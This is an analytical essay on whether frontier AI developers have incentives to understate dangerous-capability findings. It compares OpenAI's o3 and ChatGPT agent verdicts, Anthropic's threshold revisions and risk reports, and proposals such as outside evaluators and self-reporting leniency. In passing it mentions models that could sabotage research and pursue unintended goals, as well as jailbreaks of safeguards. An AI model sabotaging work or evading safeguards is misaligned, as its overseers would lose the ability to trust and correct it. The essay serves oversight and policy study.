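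A developer could stay below a compute threshold by ending a training run early, which would be a real response. It could also leave some computing out of the total where the rules are open to argument about what counts, which would be a reporting response. Outsiders would have trouble telling which it had done, because developers often don't publish their totals. If an outside estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so it could be on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

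Computing budgets also tend to grow in large steps. Suppose a developer triples its computing with each new model, going from 3 × 10²⁴ operations to 9 × 10²⁴ and then to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Its second model falls just below the European threshold by coincidence, and its third exceeds it. A single model at nine-tenths of the limit is therefore weak evidence of avoidance. It would be more suspicious if a developer repeatedly stopped there while its rivals' models kept growing.

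The leading companies have little to gain from staying below 10²⁵ operations, since they would have to give up competing at the frontier, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model anyway. Bunching is more plausible among companies just behind the frontier, which might avoid much legal work by training a slightly smaller model. Even clear bunching there would show only that legal duties influence how large a model companies train. It would be little evidence of whether they distort their findings on dangerous abilities, because the computing thresholds apply whatever a developer concludes about its model.

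### Data that would allow a better test

The French researchers resolved the question by using a second record that employers could not easily manipulate. For AI, an outside organisation could provide the equivalent by running the developers' tests on the same models. A researcher could then compare the two scores for each model, which requires far fewer models than looking for a cluster of scores just below the threshold.

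Suppose that an outside laboratory tests 40 models, and that each test has an alarm score, set in advance, that calls for a closer look. For 20 models whose outside scores are far from the alarm, the developers' own scores are on average 2 points lower than the laboratory's. For 20 models near the alarm, they are 8 points lower. If the differences within each group typically vary by 6 points, the margin of error on the comparison (one standard error) is

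6 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.9 points

The extra 6 points are about three times that, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The laboratory might be better or worse than the developers at drawing out a model's abilities, but that should affect both groups about equally. The comparison therefore depends on whether the difference grows where a low score is most useful to the developer, as under-declaring did in France at exactly 50 employees.

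If developers published every score beside its alarm score, a researcher could run another test by measuring how far each result was from its own alarm, which would put biology and hacking tests on a single scale. Nine developers with three models each and ten tests per model would produce 270 scores a year. If a tenth were near their alarms, those 27 would be roughly enough to detect an effect as large as the one for mergers, though scores from the same model would still not be independent.

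The published scores would have to include repeated and abandoned runs, with dates. Otherwise a developer could rerun a test until the score fell below the alarm threshold and report only the last result. A record of when testers stopped would also show whether they worked longer on alarming results than on reassuring ones. Researchers couldn't detect bias in the final verdict from scores alone, because no score determines the verdict at companies such as OpenAI. They would also need outside experts to judge the same evidence without knowing which company it came from, and then compare the experts' verdicts with the developer's.

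Researchers could also study what happens when the rules change. The merger study is persuasive largely because the cluster of deals just below the threshold moved whenever the threshold did. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, conceding its higher thresholds became much less consequential, so any pressure on findings about those thresholds should have eased. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of that change from the rapid improvement in Anthropic's models, ideally by comparing them with similar models from a developer whose rules had stayed the same.

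## What developers' published findings show

There are too few findings for a tally to reveal bias, but outsiders can check the published ones for it case by case. The main sources are system cards for individual models and broader risk reports. Each developer decides which scores to include and how much of its reasoning to explain.

### What would count for or against bias

A developer that was avoiding concessions might reach different verdicts on two models with similar scores, and give the less burdensome verdict to the one it released before its safeguards were ready. It might change a threshold as its models approached it. It might also support a below-threshold finding with reasoning too weak to convince an expert who had seen the evidence. An early concession on weak evidence would count against bias, as would a disclosure that embarrasses the company.

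Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Two models with similar scores may differ in ways the tests miss, and a threshold may need rewording because the developer didn't understand the danger well when it wrote it. The direction of a developer's changes is more informative than any single change. Honest corrections should sometimes make a concession more likely and sometimes less, whereas a company that wants to avoid concessions will mostly change its rules in ways that make them less likely.

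### o3 and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025 without treating it as High in biology. On 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it confirmed that o3 was still below that threshold. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family, as High. OpenAI published these results in the system card for ChatGPT agent:

| Test | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Human experts |
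|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage | – |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models | 40% on average |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | Below 42% | Below 42%, but the highest of the models | 42% median, 54% for a consensus of experts |
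| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63–80% | 63–80% | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for a consensus |
| Ten very hard questions requiring a literature search | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct | – |

In o3's own system card, OpenAI had reported a higher score of 43 per cent on the laboratory procedures, for a version that rarely refused and could browse the web. OpenAI later lowered the figure after doing more to exclude answers that a model could look up. The two cards as published therefore show a higher score for the model below the threshold than for the one OpenAI treated as past it.

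The corrected figures put ChatGPT agent ahead, but the test can't separate models that are only a few points apart. With 108 questions, the standard error on a score near 42 per cent is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 108) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points.

The strongest argument for reaching different verdicts on ChatGPT agent and o3 is that ChatGPT agent had new tools, which let it run code and combine information from many websites. SecureBio found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that didn't benefit much from this kind of research, and better on tasks that did. SecureBio thought the difference gave the model some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious person. SecureBio's testers could also get help with several parts of a complex project in a single exchange.

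The literature-search questions offer qualified support for this view. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, it would have answered four or more of the ten correctly only about one time in twenty. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a model with different weaknesses could look stronger without being stronger overall. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 had. The seven experts who tried the model for OpenAI found it weaker on tasks that required tools, where its advantage should have been greatest.

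Another explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were ready by July. In its June post, OpenAI said it had already used early versions on o3 and other models, and had drawn on that experience to improve its filters and human reviews. In the earlier model with invented numbers, if conceding costs $200 million, a developer concedes once the chance of a crossing exceeds 0.5. If conceding costs $50 million, it does so once the chance exceeds 0.125. A developer that put the chance at 0.3 for both models would therefore deny a crossing in April, when conceding cost more, and concede one in July, when it cost less.

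OpenAI said it was acting out of caution about the combined effect of small improvements. It could have applied the same reasoning to o3, which was one of those improvements. In its favour, OpenAI warned the public in June that it expected its next models to reach the High threshold, and a company hoping to avoid that finding had little reason to give such a warning.

o3 already had some of the safeguards, so the verdict made less practical difference than readers might expect from the labels. Reclassifying o3 in July would probably have taken little work too, but it would have implied that OpenAI had released the model in April without protections it needed.

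OpenAI's framework calls for alarm scores set in advance, but the ChatGPT agent system card compares the biology results with experts and earlier models without giving those scores. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to check whether ChatGPT agent set off alarms that o3 had not. The same difficulty arises with GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, the two OpenAI coding models from the dispute over California's law. They had similar cybersecurity scores, but OpenAI treated only the later one as High. In both pairs, the verdict changed with the newer model, which is consistent either with OpenAI's models slowly passing an unclear threshold or with OpenAI postponing the concession.

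### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the point at which it considers a model's ability to do AI research dangerous. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it removed that threshold when it rewrote its safety policy. It then redefined the remaining threshold twice:

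| Date in 2026 | What changed | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | One threshold remained: AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a general rewrite, which Anthropic justified mainly by the need for collective action |
| 2 April | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
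| 8 July | AI tools that only keep progress from slowing don't count as crossing the threshold | A steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration |

The April change matters because a company can double its researchers' productivity without doubling its progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the gain would have to be 81-fold (9 × 9).

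Suppose that algorithms and computing normally each contribute a threefold gain per year, for a total gain of 9. If AI doubles the rate of improvement in algorithms but computing grows at its usual pace, algorithms improve ninefold and computing threefold, for a total gain of 27. Since 27 = 9^1.5, progress is only one and a half times its normal rate. Doubling the overall rate would require a total gain of 81. Without faster growth in computing, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 27, which is three normal years of progress in one.

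The July change excludes AI speedups that only offset a slowdown. In an invented example, a company's models normally improve by 10 points a year on some scale. As improvements become harder to find, progress would fall to 4 points a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. The company is advancing two and a half times as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before, so it hasn't crossed the threshold.

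Anthropic's reason makes sense if the purpose is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But AI accounts for 60 per cent of the progress at the company in the example, and a model doing that much research could cause other problems, such as sabotaging the work. Anthropic assesses sabotage risk separately.

Some of the current wording makes a concession easier. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for progress to double if it expects that to happen, and automation need only be a plausible explanation for much of the increase. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

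Still, in February, April and July, Anthropic either narrowed what counted as crossing the threshold or settled an ambiguity in the narrower direction. It described the April update as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in its change log. It also says that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely and that adding earlier thresholds might be sensible, although it had one until February.

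Anthropic's older revisions were more mixed. In October 2024 it changed its policy so that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. But it also added its first threshold for AI research in that update, and in March 2025 it added the threshold for models that could help states' weapons programmes.

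### Whether moving a threshold replaces a finding

A developer can avoid conceding a threshold by judging its model less capable or by raising the threshold. If the model's abilities lie between the old threshold and the new one, either method means that the safeguards tied to the old threshold no longer apply.

Outsiders can more easily notice when a developer changes a capability threshold than when its testing team privately gives more weight to one score than another. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a date and a list of changes, so critics can compare the wording and challenge the reasons.

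But a below-threshold finding is at least a claim about the model that later evidence can disprove. After February, Anthropic no longer had to say whether its newer, more capable models could do everything an entry-level researcher does. Outsiders may never learn whether or when one of its models first crossed the old threshold.

Anthropic continued some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Its new risk reports also cover sabotage. But it no longer has to make the formal case for safety that the entry-level threshold required.

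Removing the threshold therefore had much of the effect for Anthropic that a below-threshold finding would have had. This doesn't establish why Anthropic made the change. A company learns most about a threshold's faults when a model gets close to it, so changes made to fix those faults tend to come at the same time as changes made for convenience.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The company reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster. But it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) adds that the growth in Anthropic's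 models' abilities was speeding up, but was not twice as fast as before AI assistance.

If Anthropic's estimate is right, the July redefinition probably didn't change the August finding. Research that isn't twice as fast as it would be without AI should fall short of the threshold even under the broader reading that Anthropic rejected in July.

That estimate is hard to check, though. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become saturated, meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on its own judgment of how fast it would have worked without AI, which outsiders cannot observe.

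The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR had already written in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct. METR had seen some unpublished material, so its criticism is stronger evidence that the reasoning was inadequate than criticism based only on the public version.

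According to the security blog, Anthropic's August rating for automated research was still "low", but held with less conviction. METR gives the February rating as "very low", so Anthropic may have raised it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) found that the August report treated automated research and weapons less formally than misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

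Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", which counts against the idea that it always chooses the most reassuring answer. But a worse rating had come to have less serious consequences for the company, because since February it has not by itself blocked a release. Dropping the promise to pause may have made the company more candid, but more capable models would also explain the higher rating.

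### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In cybersecurity it also has a lower "alert threshold", which Gemini 3 Pro reached. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at cybersecurity tasks, but Google again found the model past the alert threshold and short of the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

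OpenAI gave different verdicts to models with similar scores. Google gave the same verdict to models of different ability, which isn't suspicious in itself because more than one model can fall between the alert level and the critical level. But unless Google publishes how far each model is from the critical level, outsiders can't tell how much room is left. Google also has less to gain from denying that a model has reached the critical level, because it already applied safeguards at the alert stage.

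Google has also revised its rules often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists a first version in May 2024 and updates in February and September 2025. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, Google also strengthened its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These changes made the rules stricter while Google's models were improving, so developers don't always loosen their rules as they approach a threshold.

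Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google acknowledged that AI was automating some parts of the research but said humans remained involved.

The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a rather different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He called AI's help in improving its successors a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

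Both statements could be true. If AI halves the time spent on a stage that takes up 40 per cent of a project, the whole project takes 80 per cent as long, which makes it 1.25 times as fast. One person could call that a major factor, while another could say it was not a significant end-to-end acceleration. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more releases, and did not suggest that the process ran without people.

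The difference is still a problem for anyone relying on the October report. A company has a reason to describe AI's contribution more modestly in a document about danger than in a financial newspaper. If Google published how much time AI saved at each stage, readers wouldn't have to decide what it meant by "significant" and "major".

### Developers that publish less

xAI tested Grok 4.20 for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under its own safety framework. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, it describes its methods and results in all three areas. It assesses these abilities separately from the model's behaviour when someone tries to misuse it. That is a useful distinction, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

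Meta has a weaker record. Fortune reported in 2025 that AI safety experts had criticised the model cards for Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as too thin. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A developer can sometimes avoid publishing a finding by deciding that a model doesn't need a safety report.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies for its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability tests in biology or chemistry for its R1 model, and it counted more than ten such tests for Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek and Meta may have published more about later models, but these examples show a limit to any search for bias in published findings. Critics can examine hundreds of pages from Anthropic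 but have nothing to compare from a company that publishes no tests, so judging developers only by flaws in what they publish would make the most secretive ones look best.

### Concessions that count against bias

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both conceded dangerous capability thresholds in biology without definitive evidence that their models had reached them. A developer determined to avoid conceding could have cited the uncertainty and kept its ordinary safeguards.

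But both companies had already prepared stronger safeguards, which made conceding easier. These cases are good evidence that developers sometimes concede a threshold when they aren't sure a model has crossed it, and weaker evidence about what they do when conceding would force them to hold a model back.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because Anthropic announced the danger before it had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity may have meant it gave up less by not releasing the model generally, but the company could have avoided most of the attention by saying less about what the model could do.

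OpenAI's announcement that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity is weaker evidence of candour than it would have been before the Hugging Face breach, because a denial would have been hard to sustain afterwards.

### What outsiders can't see

Developers sometimes discover that they have misunderstood their own safety measures. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Publishing an embarrassing mistake is a sign of candour, but people outside the company could not have discovered it during those eleven months.

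Errors in testing can be just as hard to see. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own work and found that some evaluations had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions tend to make a model look less capable. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but outsiders would not have known about that risk from the scores alone.

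Internal records could show much more clearly than published scores whether a developer acted out of caution or convenience. For o3 and ChatGPT agent, useful records would include OpenAI's alarm scores, its safety committee's estimates for each model, and any discussion of whether the safeguards were ready. If the committee thought both models were equally likely to be past the threshold, the more likely explanation would be that conceding had become less burdensome by July. If its estimate rose after SecureBio's tests, OpenAI's account would be more convincing.

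Anthropic's policy requires it to give outside reviewers almost all of any risk report they review and lets them publish their disagreements. But the report need not include the drafts, abandoned tests or discussions of cost that would show how the company reached its conclusion.

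## How honest concessions could be made cheaper

In the model with invented numbers, a developer concedes when the chance p that its model has crossed a threshold is greater than

C / (q × L)

Here C is the cost of conceding ($200 million), q the chance that a wrong denial comes to light (one in five) and L the developer's loss if it does ($2 billion), so the developer concedes once p passes 0.5. Changing any of the three moves that point:

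| Change | Developer concedes when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| C falls to $40 million | 0.10 |
| q rises to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| L rises to $4 billion | 0.25 |
| C falls to $40 million and q rises to 0.5 | 0.04 |

Society wanted a concession once p passed 0.02, so a gap remains even in the last row. The formula leaves out how well the safeguards work. A developer could also lower C by switching off half its filters, so a remedy is worth having only if it reduces what a developer loses by conceding honestly and leaves the public at least as well protected.

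### Cheaper safeguards and smaller steps

Better engineering is the least controversial way to lower C, because nobody loses if a cheaper safeguard stops attacks as well as the old one did. Such work made Anthropic's newer classifiers much cheaper to run. Governments could pay for it before any developer needs it, which would help smaller companies most, because they have fewer engineers to spare. But if the details are published, attackers can study them too.

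A framework can also replace one large jump in requirements with several small ones. Suppose a developer divides its $200 million of safeguards into five steps of $40 million. It would concede each step once p passed 0.1, but only if a wrong denial still cost it $2 billion. If people thought that denying one small step was only a fifth as bad, L would fall to $400 million:

$40 million / (0.2 × $400 million) = 0.5

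Dividing a capability threshold into smaller steps helps only if lying about a step still has serious consequences for the developer. The steps also have to introduce protection earlier, as Google DeepMind's alert threshold does by calling for some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. If a developer instead phases in safeguards that a dangerous model needs all at once, the public is worse off.

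Governments could also help companies defend against attacks by the most capable states, for instance by vetting staff or sharing intelligence about attackers. If the government covered $160 million of the $200 million, the developer's C would fall to $40 million with every safeguard still in place, and taxpayers would pay the other $160 million. The government would also gain more influence over the company, which some developers may not want after the export order of June 2026. And if the government paid only after a concession, a developer might concede to get the money.

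Part of C is business lost to rivals, say $120 million of the $200 million. A law requiring every comparable developer to adopt the same safeguards would reduce C to $80 million, and the developer would then concede once p passed 0.2. The law would also put safeguards on more models.

But such a law wouldn't work if it bound only developers that judge their own models dangerous. A rival could escape it by denying the danger, and the honest company would still lose the $120 million. Lawmakers would need either a trigger that is hard to dispute, such as computing power, or someone other than the developer to decide which models have crossed a threshold.

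### Letting outsiders make the finding

If an outside body decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, what the developer stands to lose no longer directly affects the decision. The developer can still influence the evidence, for instance by giving evaluators little time or poor tools. It may also influence the evaluators if it chooses and pays them.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of that kind of influence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other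 people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then reduced their pollution.

The false readings in Gujarat clustered just below a threshold, even though the people reporting them were nominally independent. The same could happen when an AI developer hires its own evaluators, so how evaluators are chosen and paid matters as much as their formal independence.

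Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would see much the same systems and data as its own risk teams, check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun. Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the arrangement mainly raises q, the chance that a wrong denial is discovered.

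Evaluators can also raise false alarms. Let e be the chance that they wrongly contradict a developer whose model really is below the threshold, and suppose the accusation does as much damage as a correct one. The developer then concedes when

C < L × (p × q + (1 − p) × e)

If evaluators catch half of dangerous models (q = 0.5) and never flag a safe one, the developer does better by conceding only when the probability that its model is dangerous (p) exceeds 0.2. If evaluators wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models (e = 0.05), p has to exceed only about 0.11. If e is 10 per cent, the developer does better by conceding for any model with even a slight chance of being dangerous. Customers would then put up with safeguards on many harmless models, and concessions would not help anyone tell which models are dangerous. Evaluators therefore need enough time and access to clear safe models as well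 as catch dangerous ones.

Employees may see drafts and abandoned tests that outsiders don't. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have its regular clearance, and lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously. Suppose that each person who knows a finding is wrong has a 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. If four people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks up is

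1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

Letting ten more people read the evidence, for a total of fourteen, would raise q from about 0.2 to 0.51 without weakening any safeguard.

Colleagues influence one another, so the real gain would be smaller. An internal hotline also helps less than calculated, because the company can ignore the reports. Legal protection like California's for staff who go to the authorities matters more.

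### Reports with no automatic consequence

Anthropic has partly separated the finding from the duty, since a bad risk report no longer requires a pause by itself.

The case for this is that a company with less to lose can describe the evidence as it is. It can write that a danger is 30 per cent likely instead of having to argue that the model is on one side of a threshold. Williams and Freund point out that no other leading developer explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

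The objection is that an accurate report protects nobody unless someone acts on it. An invented example shows how often someone would have to act. A developer has ten AI models, of which eight each have a 30 per cent chance of being past a threshold and two each have a 70 per cent chance. As in the original model, a dangerous AI model without safeguards does $10 billion of harm.

Under an automatic duty, the developer concedes for the two riskier models and protects them. It denies the danger of the other eight, which leaves an expected harm of 8 × $3 billion, or $24 billion. Without the duty, it reports honestly on all ten. The expected harm is $38 billion if nobody acts, because the two riskier models now lack safeguards as well. If a share r of the reports leads to safeguards, perhaps because of public pressure, the new system does better when

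38 × (1 − r) < 24

so r has to exceed about 0.37.

But r can't be too high either. Reporting honestly has an expected cost of r × $200 million, since the developer has to pay for safeguards when a report leads to them. Wrongly denying the danger of one of the eight models has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $120 million. Once r passes 0.6, honesty costs more than denial, so the developer goes back to denying.

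The exact range depends on the invented figures, but the conflict doesn't, because a report that reliably led to protection would also cost the developer money. The automatic duty may also be less valuable than it seems. If there was only an even chance that the developer would keep its promise for the two riskier models, reports would do better than the duty once r passed about 0.18. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, so in their view the company gave up less than its critics believed.

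Anthropic's reports reduce what a developer loses by being honest, but whether they leave the public as well protected depends on people outside the company. Raising q avoids this problem because it increases what a developer loses by denying and leaves the duty in place.

### Leniency for people who report themselves

Other regulators have faced a similar problem and responded by punishing people less if they come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose the fine for an offence is $1 million and offenders have a 10 per cent chance of being caught. An offender who stays quiet will pay $100,000 on average. If the state charges those who confess $99,000, they are slightly better off confessing. A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about $100,000, so the rule deters it almost as much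 as before, and the state spends less on investigations.

The size of the discount is crucial. If confessing cost nothing, everybody would confess, but nobody would have a reason to obey the rule.

This theory doesn't apply directly to AI, because crossing a capability threshold is not an offence and much of what a developer pays afterwards is for safeguards. Letting it spend less on them would leave the model less protected. Leniency makes more sense for penalties, such as a fine for having missed a danger in an earlier model. In the example with a $300 million fine, a developer with a 20 per cent chance of being fined after conceding would concede only if p exceeded 0.63. That figure would fall to 0.48 if the regulator promised not to fine any developer that reported promptly and held its model back until the safeguards were ready.

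Such a promise could also make companies more willing to revisit old findings, such as OpenAI's verdict on o3.

#### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

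The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

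The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the penalty if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the pilot had not had another in the previous five years.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, which NASA uses to warn about hazards such as confusing charts. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft and training improved over the same period. Pilots can also abuse the system by filing a report to protect themselves whenever they think somebody noticed a mistake, though the five-year rule limits how often this works.

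Pilots trust NASA's incident reporting system largely because NASA receives the reports but doesn't issue the punishments. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for common protocols for reporting AI incidents, and a body like NASA could receive those reports. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies could have built a leading model, so readers might guess which one filed the report.

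#### Environmental audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its audit policy in 1995. Under the current version, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks must normally disclose it within 21 days and correct it within 60. In return, the EPA waives the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that a company discloses only after inspectors have found them.

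The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. An AI regulator would need a similar power. In the earlier example of a late release, each month's delay cost a developer $200 million, so without that power, a developer that released a model two months before its safeguards were ready and then confessed would keep a gain of $400 million.

The results of the EPA's policy are mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, often mistakes in reporting or record-keeping. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies complied better with the rules after disclosing violations, and that regulators inspected them less. Fewer inspections were a reasonable reward in these cases, but a company could abuse the policy by confessing to small offences so that inspectors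 don't look for large ones. An AI developer could likewise report many trivial jailbreaks and say little about what its model can do.

In an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Companies seem to disclose in return for leniency mainly when they think they might otherwise be caught, so offering leniency to AI developers would probably do little without outside evaluators or employees who can speak up.

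### A common scale for jailbreaks

Since June 2026, a developer that admits its model is dangerous has also had to consider how the government might respond when somebody finds a flaw in the safeguards. In the earlier example, Fable's eighteen-day suspension cost $120 million. A one-in-four chance of a similar suspension would add $30 million to C.

When Anthropic restored the model, it pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

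| Criterion | Scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives even experts much more help than existing tools do |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
| Discoverability | People can easily find it online |

Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Officials who saw that score might have asked for a repair instead of ordering a suspension. If its scores are accurate, the scale could therefore reduce what developers lose by being honest without removing any safeguard.

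Anthropic has not yet explained how to combine the four scores, and a simple average would be risky. On a hypothetical scale of 1 to 5, a jailbreak that gives enormous help with many attacks but is obscure and hard to use might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. It would average 3, the same as a jailbreak that scored 3 on everything, but it could quickly become much more dangerous if somebody published simple instructions.

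The first criterion also compares the jailbreak with tools that are already available, including other AI models. As rivals release stronger models, the same jailbreak will score lower, even if it does as much harm as before. Competitor clauses have the same weakness. A fixed baseline would avoid this problem, and so would having someone other than the developers assign the scores.

### Amodei's outline for a law

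*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in a November 2026 essay. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and could block their training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every leading developer would have to host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the use of AI to improve AI and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

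This plan would lower C, because rivals would face the same rules, and raise q, because outsiders would test the models. Dangerous findings would still have a consequence, which they lack in Anthropic's own reports. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After the events of June, a developer would have good reason to ask for such a procedure before telling the government more.

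One part of the plan could give developers a new reason to understate a model's capabilities. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. If the law imposed a much longer wait only on significantly better models, a developer would gain by describing a new model as a modest improvement. Requiring the wait for every new model, or having someone outside the company decide which models qualify, would remove that incentive.

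Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto any regulation they passed. Amodei accepts that companies can't solve the problem alone, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

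They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which falls from about 1.39 to 1.10 in this example. They measure it after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

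A number like this leaves less room for optimistic interpretation than a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". But publishing it also helps competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give them a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. If every developer published such figures, each would lose some secrecy but learn about its rivals.

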